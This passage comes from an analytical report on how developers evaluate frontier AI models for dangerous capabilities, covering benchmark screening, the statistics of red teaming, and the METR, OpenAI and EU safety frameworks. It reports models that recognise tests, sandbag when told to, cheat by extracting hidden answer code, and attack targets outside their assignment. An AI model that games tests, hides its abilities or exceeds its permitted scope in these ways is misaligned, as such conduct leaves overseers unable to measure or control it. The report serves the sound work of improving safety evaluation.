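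Measured awareness of being tested also depends on the questions used. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked badly on another, and using a fixed set lowered scores by up to 0.08. The study measures only what models can do when asked, so it does not show whether they think about being tested during ordinary work.

Another approach is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The table combines results from such searches in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) and OpenAI's card for Astra. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, ran the last two tests.

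| Model | Setting | Mentioned a test unprompted | Recognised it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI's tests | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI's tests | 2.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment evaluation | About 9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests | 27.7% | – |
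| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests | 41.1% | – |

A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. Such remarks became much rarer from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while the ability to recognise a test nearly quadrupled. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats counts of these remarks as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Even a full record of a model's reasoning may not be enough. OpenAI found that after long training some models reasoned so elaborately about how they would be graded that researchers could not tell whether the models believed they were being tested.

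Whether this awareness changes results is less clear. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 53% fewer serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra than for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's text referred to a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Stated awareness of testing therefore does not explain Astra's better behaviour, although unstated awareness still could. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence either way.

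A model might get a low capability score because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. The experiment shows that the models can sandbag when told to, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so unasked.

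### When the model cheats

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and used its reasoning to get around the test. The tester then has to decide how much weight to give such a result.

That decision made a very large difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

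| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. None of the three rules for counting cheating is satisfactory. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

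METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could get different rates from the same model.

Whether to give credit for stolen answers depends partly on what the developer wants to predict. There is good reason to give none when forecasting how well a model writes software. But getting past the test's protections is itself a sign of skill at cyber offence, so a score of zero would hide evidence that a developer forecasting that skill needs.

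### What a clean result proves

A clean result is a test run in which no dangerous ability or failure appeared. Kaur works out how much evidence it provides. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability p, independently of its other answers. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developer is weighing a worse harm rate p₁ against a better one p₀, a clean result multiplies the odds of the worse rate by

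Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A value near 1 means that the result has barely changed the odds.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's rate of complying with such requests is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is Λ = (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77. After a clean result, a developer who started with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44%, because a model with that rate complies with none of the 520 prompts 59% of the time.

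The same test is far more informative about common failures. With rival rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds of the worse rate, and all 520 cut them about 14-fold. Solving the formula for n gives approximately

n ≈ ln(reduction in odds)/(p₁ − p₀)

so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many prompts. Kaur gives these numbers for a worse rate and a better rate half as high:

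| Worse harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A single harmful answer can be evidence for the lower of two possible harm rates. A model with a harm rate of 1% should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one cuts the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate to about a seventh of what they were. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer raises the odds of the higher rate by about half.

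These calculations are about how often a model does harm, but capability findings often concern whether it can do something at all. One reproduced success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, while a clean result is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a model that rarely shows the ability would probably produce the same result.

The assumption of independent trials is also generous to the tester. Benchmark writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. If the prompts come in families of m, and answers within a family have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly

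n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 520 prompts come in families of 10, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 274 independent prompts. With families of 25, that falls to about 153.

Evaluation awareness is an extreme case, because recognising the test once can affect all of a model's answers. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. It will then produce a clean result at least 20% of the time, however many prompts the developer adds. Λ therefore can't fall below 0.2, so a clean result can't reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by more than a factor of five.

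A clean result also applies only to the kind of situation tested. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and left a tempting target outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI warned that this result did not show Astra would respect every boundary. In a different simulation run by UK AISI, where the internet seemed to be available by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not know how much this influenced the attacks, so the results may overstate what it would do on a real network.

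### The same limit on red teams

The same arithmetic applies to expert red teaming, with q₁ and q₀ in place of p₁ and p₀. Here q₁ is the chance that a whole campaign finds the danger in a model that has it, and q₀ is the chance that the campaign reports a danger in an acceptable model. A clean campaign multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

A good red team can be very informative. In one of Kaur's invented examples, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, so a single clean campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds by the same factor when the two harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%.

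If a weaker team has a q₁ of 30% and a q₀ of 3%, a clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72. That is only slightly more evidence about the rare harm than 520 clean prompts provide, and the developer would need about seven clean campaigns to cut the odds tenfold.

A red-teaming campaign counts as one trial regardless of its length, because the attempts within it depend on one another. For example, an expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the last reply has run one trial. A second trial requires different people to start again without the first team's notes. Few developers have the resources to run many trials, and two teams may reach different results.

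A developer can estimate q₁ by giving the red team a model known to have the dangerous ability and measuring how often the team finds that ability. Kaur observes that companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report the discovery rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a clean campaign is closer to the ninefold example or the much weaker one.

### How much better testing can repair

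Developers can fix many of these faults. The simplest remedy for refusals is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained or altered not to refuse. OpenAI ran both a helpful-only and an ordinary version of Astra on several biology tests. On predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a warning threshold of 0.60. On a test of how viruses interact with host cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain why Astra stayed below these thresholds. The protein result also shows that the helpful-only version does not always score higher, so a developer should run both and keep the higher score, as OpenAI did.

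Better elicitation can also reveal hidden ability, and the prizes at Petrov and Volkov's contests totaled only $7,500. A developer can reuse a good agent on the next model. But the gain on InterCode-CTF took five weeks, about as long as the expert testing that a cheap benchmark is meant to avoid. The developer also never learns how much ability remains hidden. OpenAI tried a variety of prompts and agent software on Astra and still calls its results a lower bound.

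*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploit flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reason for longer, though the effect varied considerably between models. A developer who raises the reasoning effort to get a model's best performance may therefore have more cheating to account for when scoring the results.

Neither remedy does much about a model that underperforms on purpose. A helpful-only version no longer refuses, but it may still recognise a test and hold back. If the reference model performs as well as it can and the new model does not, q₁ will be too high and a clean result will look more reassuring than it should.

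METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. Because OpenAI had caught and reported the cheating and concealment, METR thought OpenAI would probably catch more serious problems too. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer such signs, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released about two months later, misbehaved much less in OpenAI's tests, but in the coding simulation it mentioned more often than Sol did that it was being tested. Either better alignment or a greater ability to recognise tests would explain the drop in misbehaviour. OpenAI's comparison excluding tasks where the model showed test awareness is useful, but it can't rule out the second explanation.

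## Using a cheap score to decide when to test in depth

A developer can use a cheap benchmark to choose which versions of a model go to the red team, without treating a low score as proof of safety. Doctors similarly use mammograms to decide who should have a biopsy, even though a mammogram can't diagnose cancer. If the developer uses the score only for this choice, its value depends on how often the choice is wrong and how much harm the wrong choices do.

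### A benchmark as a screening test

Suppose a developer makes 200 versions of its models, and a red team that examined all of them would flag 10 as dangerous. The developer can't pay for 200 campaigns, so it sends the red team only the versions that score above a certain level on a benchmark. Three measures describe how well this trigger works:

- Sensitivity is the share of the 10 dangerous versions that score above the trigger.
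- Specificity is the share of the 190 other versions that score below it.
- Precision is the share of the versions sent to the red team that turn out to be dangerous.

The table compares two possible triggers.

| | Higher trigger | Lower trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 80% | 50% |
| Dangerous versions caught | 9 | 9.9 on average |
| False alarms | 38 | 95 |
| Versions tested in depth | 47 | About 105 |
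| Dangerous versions missed | 1 | 0.1 on average |
| Precision | 19% | 9% |

Lowering the trigger more than doubles the red team's work and cuts the misses tenfold. More than nine in ten campaigns then find nothing, because when only 1 version in 20 is dangerous, most alarms will be false unless specificity is extremely high. To combine 90% sensitivity with 90% precision, the developer could have only one false alarm among the 190 harmless versions, a specificity of 99.5%.

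These results also change as models improve. If 40 of the 200 versions were dangerous, the higher trigger would have a precision of 53%, but it would miss four versions instead of one. A developer whose red team found more dangers per campaign could conclude that the trigger was working better, even though it was missing more dangerous versions.

The definitions treat the red team's verdict as the truth. A danger that neither the benchmark nor the red team detects does not count as a miss, so the real number of misses may be higher.

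### How the cost of a miss sets the trigger

Let T be the cost of testing one version in depth, and M the expected cost of releasing a dangerous version that nobody tested. The higher trigger costs 47T + M in total, and the lower one costs 104.9T + 0.1M. The lower trigger is therefore cheaper if

57.9T < 0.9M, or M > 64T

The 1,500 hours of outside testing on Beam would cost $150,000 at the assumed rate of $100 an hour. If T is $150,000, the lower trigger is worth its extra cost once a miss costs more than about $9.7 million, and testing all 200 versions is worthwhile above about 951T, or $143 million.

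OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if only one missed model in a thousand led to $200 billion in damage, M would be $200 million. The total cost would then be $207 million with the higher trigger, about $36 million with the lower one and $30 million with no trigger. With these invented error rates, a cheap score helps ration tests for moderate harms but not for severe ones.

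By the same reasoning, a developer should test a single version when P × M > T, where P is the probability that the version is dangerous given its score. With the figures above, the developer should test any version with more than a 0.075% chance of being dangerous. This assumes that the red team always finds the danger. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, each test prevents less harm and the threshold rises to 0.25%. Such a developer may gain more from improving its red team than from sending it more models.

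Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate M and set the trigger too high. This is a reason for someone else to set the trigger, or at least review it.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

The two triggers in the first table could be two points on the same benchmark's scale. If benchmark scores and red-team results both follow bell curves, and experts flag the top 5% of versions, the correlation between the two determines how many versions the developer must test:

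| Correlation | Versions to test, of 200, to catch 90% of the dangerous ones | To catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 97 | 161 |
| 0.8 | 42 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 50 |

In the earlier example of frontier models with a narrow spread of ability, the correlation shrank from 0.8 to 0.55. At 0.55, a developer that wants to catch 99% of the dangerous versions has to test four fifths of all versions in depth, so screening avoids only a fifth of the tests.

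This calculation assumes that the benchmark is equally accurate at every level of ability. A real benchmark may not be, and a trigger for in-depth testing needs accuracy only around the level at which models become dangerous. In an invented example, eight models take two bicycle quizzes, and mechanics flag any model that can guide a beginner through at least 30 repairs.

| Repairs, of 50 | Quiz A | Quiz B |
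|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 |
| 8 | 25 | 45 |
| 12 | 35 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 35 |
| 28 | 75 | 40 |
| 32 (flagged) | 58 | 80 |
| 40 (flagged) | 90 | 85 |

Quiz A correlates with the number of repairs at 0.96 and Quiz B at only 0.75. But with Quiz A, the developer has to set the trigger no higher than 58 and test four models to catch both flagged ones. With Quiz B, a trigger of 60 selects only the two flagged models. Quiz B ranks the weak models badly, which lowers its correlation but doesn't change which models get tested, because none of the weak ones scores near the trigger. A study of a proposed trigger should therefore include many models close to the danger level and report which of them the trigger misses.

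Dangerous models are rare, so a trigger's sensitivity is hard to measure. If a trigger catches all 10 dangerous versions in a study, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, because a trigger with that sensitivity would catch all 10 about 5% of the time. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 dangerous versions with no misses. Nobody has that many, so a developer that claims 99% is relying more on a margin of safety than on data.

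The developer must also red-team some versions that score below the trigger. If it tests only the versions above, it will never discover a miss, and the trigger will appear to have perfect sensitivity.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that smaller developers can adapt. It comes close to a pure screening scheme, because a developer runs only cheap tests until a model fails one of three conditions:

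1. The model scores below a ceiling on every one of a list of general benchmarks, such as MMLU for knowledge and HumanEval for programming.
2. It scores below a ceiling on every one of a second list, with benchmarks for CBRN weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research.
3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

As soon as one condition fails, the developer must begin in-depth evaluation. METR leaves the ceilings blank but gives reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, another protocol test, the average expert scores 38.4% and GPT-4o scores 20%. METR wants the hazard ceilings to be well below both the expert and reference model scores because it regards simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". METR thus accepts many false alarms in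 order to miss few dangerous models.

Requiring a model to stay below every ceiling also raises sensitivity. If three benchmarks each had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors were independent, a dangerous model would have a 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, chance of exceeding at least one ceiling. Specificity would fall to 0.9³, or 73%. About 61 of the 200 versions would go to the red team, compared with 105 under the single lower trigger, which had about the same sensitivity. Real benchmarks share the general ability factor and their errors often coincide, so the actual gain would be smaller.

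The third condition covers specialised training, whose effects general benchmarks may miss.

Under METR's rule, after a model has crossed a ceiling, the developer repeats the in-depth evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last model evaluated. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Comparing each model with the last one evaluated matters because smaller increases can add up. If each new model used twice the effective compute of the one before, METR's rule would require a test for every second model, whereas applying the same threshold to consecutive models would never require one.

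The developer also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, regardless of compute, because better prompting, tools and further training can improve a model with little extra compute. If a dangerous ability appears at a random point in the six months, the next scheduled evaluation will be three months away on average.

METR also asks developers to forecast how much compute would take a model over the ceilings, so that they can book expert testers in time. Developers may change a ceiling, but a committee must approve the change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer must publish it. These conditions make it harder for developers to quietly raise a ceiling after seeing an inconvenient score.

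METR distinguishes two kinds of published score for developers that have reached the in-depth stage. An early warning threshold is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks a hazardous ability. A hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of how a model with that ability would score. Only the early warning threshold is a suitable trigger for in-depth testing. A developer that used the indicator instead would miss half of the models with the ability if they scored above and below it equally often.

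### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a similar division of labour for companies at the frontier. Its scalable evaluations are automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Its deep dives include expert red-teaming, consultations and costly outside studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI says it relies on scalable evaluations because releases are frequent.

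OpenAI runs the scalable tests on every model the framework covers before release. An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, asks for a deep dive, or concludes that the model is below the danger level. The group may recommend no further action if no score crosses its indicative threshold, and it may decide without a deep dive even if one does. Scores therefore influence whether in-depth testing happens but don't require it, which makes OpenAI's thresholds looser than METR's ceilings. This discretion is useful when a score is obviously misleading, but it also means outsiders can't predict from a score what the company will do.

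OpenAI first applied this version of the framework to o3 and o4-mini. The group judged both models below the "High" level in all three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI wants tests with both "high precision and high recall", where recall is another name for sensitivity. As the screening arithmetic shows, achieving both is hard while dangerous models remain rare. If a test can't do both, OpenAI should prefer recall and use the deep dives to rule out false alarms.

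AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent than the cheap, scalable evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, one purpose of the deep dives is to check that the scalable evaluations measure the right things. OpenAI can check this properly only if it runs some deep dives on models that scored below the indicative thresholds. The 2025 framework mentions "periodic" deeper dives, which allows such checks, but the decision procedure doesn't require them.

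OpenAI also uses biological evaluations as indicators of chemical capability, because biological threats could be more severe. The chemists' findings on Claude Mythos 5 suggest that a biology score could be a poor basis for deciding when to test chemical capability in depth.

The second clause covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing a model it has already judged to be below "High". These ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think that capability has increased significantly. An automated benchmark is the obvious way to check for such an increase. The check should include tests in each dangerous subject, because fine-tuning can improve a model in one subject alone, as it did for GPT-Rosalind in biology.

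OpenAI also says it may seek outside tests of its safeguards, particularly for models above "High". Using capability scores to decide when to run these tests is sensible because the scores can show whether breaking a safeguard would give attackers anything dangerous, even though they predict resistance to attack poorly.

### Treating a threshold as reached

Sometimes a developer can't tell in time whether a model has reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It adds that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level but that a high score on them does not prove a model has reached it, which is how a sensitive screening test with low precision should work.

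OpenAI followed this sequence with Astra. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two danger levels, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment during training. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the "Critical" threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

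The precaution turned out to be right in this case, and OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards before it had a final answer. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often such precautions are false alarms. For that, OpenAI would have to publish the outcome each time it treats a model as over a threshold and later learns more.

Anthropic made similar decisions about Claude Opus 4, for which it could not rule out a need for stricter safeguards, and Mythos 5, which it would have placed in the CB-1 category by default. Whether to test first or assume the worst depends partly on the cost of the safeguards. Let S be that cost, including the harmless requests that stricter filters will refuse. Testing first costs T + P × S, since the developer adds the safeguards only if the model proves dangerous. Assuming the worst costs S. The assumption is cheaper if

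S < T/(1 − P)

If T is $150,000 and P is 20%, roughly the precision of the higher trigger, the developer should assume the worst if the safeguards cost less than $187,500. If P is 80%, the limit rises to $750,000. Waiting for the test results also has drawbacks, which strengthens the case for assuming the worst. A company can often reuse suitable filters from an earlier model cheaply, but new safeguards can cost much more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. She also reports that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the clauses on scalable evaluations may change.

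A developer that assumes a model is dangerous as a precaution needs less in-depth testing, but still has to test whether the safeguards work and whether the model has also reached the next capability level.

### The European Union's code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

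Unlike METR's ceilings, the code's "trigger points" determine when a company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated. Companies that sign the code choose the points themselves and must justify them. A point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a change in who can use the model. The company then uses the results, along with incident reports and information from users, to decide whether to test more deeply. The code sets no score that requires deeper testing.

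Even if a model scores low, the company must complete a full assessment with rigorous evaluations, strong elicitation and open-ended testing before putting the model on the EU market. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for this work for most risks and methods. Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part. The company must repeat the full assessment if the model's capabilities change materially. For its most capable models, it must normally send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

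Cheap scores have their greatest effect through an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. A company may compare a new model with a reference model, normally one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on light-weight benchmarks, both of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
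3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

A company may ignore minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, but it must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. If benchmark scores qualify the model for the exception, the company can skip outside evaluators for that risk. It must still do its own assessment, including testing, but need not repeat earlier work that remains valid.

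Including general ability in the second condition is wise. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on the older virology tests, though experts found it stronger. Under a rule based on those tests alone, it would have skipped in-depth testing. General benchmarks would probably have triggered that testing, since Anthropic considered Mythos 5 stronger overall than its earlier models.

But the condition is hard to apply literally. Suppose a new version is exactly as capable as the reference model, and the company runs six benchmarks with independent errors. The chance that the new version scores no higher on any of them is about 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so almost all equally capable versions would fail. The company therefore needs some tolerance. On a test of 300 questions with scores near 50%, the difference between two equally capable models has a standard error of about 4 points. Allowing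 two standard errors on each benchmark would let 87% of equally capable versions qualify, but a tolerance of 8 points could hide a real improvement. To reduce it to 2 points, the company would need about 5,000 questions per benchmark, or fewer if both versions tend to get the same questions right.

Small gains can also accumulate. A similarly safe model that has completed its own full assessment can apparently become the next reference model, even if no outsider tested it. If each of five versions scored 2 points above the one before, the fifth would be 10 points above the last version outsiders tested. The third condition might stop a careful company before that point, but a rule like METR's, which measures growth from the last model evaluated in depth, would do so more reliably.

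The exception's main weakness is that it can miss changes in safeguards. The required benchmarks measure capabilities, and the third condition covers only safeguard changes that the company knows about or could reasonably suspect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly three times its predecessor's risk score on FORTRESS, a change that general benchmarks would not have revealed. The company's own assessment must still include attacks on its safeguards, so the exception would remove only the second opinion. Adding a safeguard benchmark to the second condition would improve the exception at little cost.

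### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a very cheap score as a common measure across companies. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next in a text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

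A lower score means better predictions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, and that skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as it fell. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Crossing a limit would therefore require new safety methods as well as new tests. He has not proposed a first limit or a date.

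One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can compute it during training, before the finished product exists. Another is that it reflects better training methods as well as greater computing power. For that reason, a METR commentator called Tenobrus considers it a better basis for pacing development than compute alone, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

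Perplexity has serious disadvantages for predicting red-team findings. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several that Pachocki himself raises: it does not correspond to any task people care about, companies measure it on different data, and it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which have greatly increased what models can do. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief also objects that the companies' scores are not directly comparable. A developer could reasonably use perplexity where METR uses effective compute, as a sign that a new model may differ greatly from the last one. The developer would still need benchmarks on actual tasks to catch improvements from later training and tools.

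### Developers who optimise for the trigger

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but they have a reason to want low ones when a high score triggers in-depth testing. A developer that wants to avoid months of expert testing can put little effort into elicitation or train the model to refuse the questions. It can also remove the facts that a public test covers and leave closely related knowledge in place. Removing those facts is a benefit of the trigger if it makes the model less dangerous, but otherwise it only makes the trigger less sensitive.

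Testers can keep some tests private and replace them regularly. Suppose a model scores 40% on 200 public questions and 55% on 200 private ones of equal difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance and should itself be a reason to test in depth. Each new set of questions differs somewhat in difficulty, so testers have to run it on older models, preferably ones that a red team has already examined, before they can decide which score should trigger in-depth testing.

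Keeping the questions private doesn't solve the problem of weak elicitation if the developer runs the tests. METR recommends publishing the scores and having an outside auditor review them, which would help if the auditor could also see how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

A time limit is harder to manipulate if it requires in-depth testing regardless of the score. METR's six-month rule applies only after a model has failed one of the template's three conditions, so a developer can avoid it by keeping its scores artificially low. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply from the start. Even then, a developer could make its biggest changes just after an evaluation, so a time limit works best combined with a limit on growth in compute or capability.

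Random checks are another defence, and they can also reveal dangerous versions that the score missed. With the higher trigger in the first example, 153 of the 200 versions would go untested, and one of them would be dangerous. If the developer red-teamed 10 of the 153 at random, it would have only a 6.5% chance of finding that version. Such checks would produce useful estimates of sensitivity only if many developers pooled their results over several years. They might deter manipulation sooner, because a developer would not know which low-scoring version the red team would examine.

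### When every frontier model is over the trigger

The strongest models already exceed many of the scores that developers chose as warning thresholds, partly because the benchmarks are saturated. When every new frontier model exceeds a threshold, the threshold has zero specificity, its precision equals the share of those models that are dangerous, and it no longer saves experts any work.

Developers can respond by moving to harder tests or by testing every major frontier model in depth. The EU code largely takes the second approach, since most new models need a full assessment regardless of their scores. This is reasonable for the few companies and releases involved, because missing a serious risk could be catastrophic.

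Old triggers are still useful for models behind the frontier, which are far more numerous. METR's template sets its general ceilings below the state of the art in early 2024. If a small model stays well below them even with good elicitation and web access, its developer can reasonably skip expert testing for catastrophic risks.

Open-weight models need a lower trigger than closed ones with similar abilities. If a company discovers a danger after release, it can withdraw a closed model or add filters, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so M is larger for open-weight models. Their score should also come from a version of the model that the testers have trained further to bring out its abilities, since users can do the same. OpenAI includes such training in its tests when it plans to release the weights. It also treats a decision to release the weights of an existing model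 as a possible reason for a new assessment.

Screening with benchmarks could save the most work on updates to existing models. A company may change a model many times a year, and most changes will have little effect on dangerous abilities. It can run the same benchmarks on each update and compare the results with those of the last version that experts examined. It should also rerun a set of attacks to test the safeguards, because a small change in training can weaken a model's refusals without changing its capability scores.
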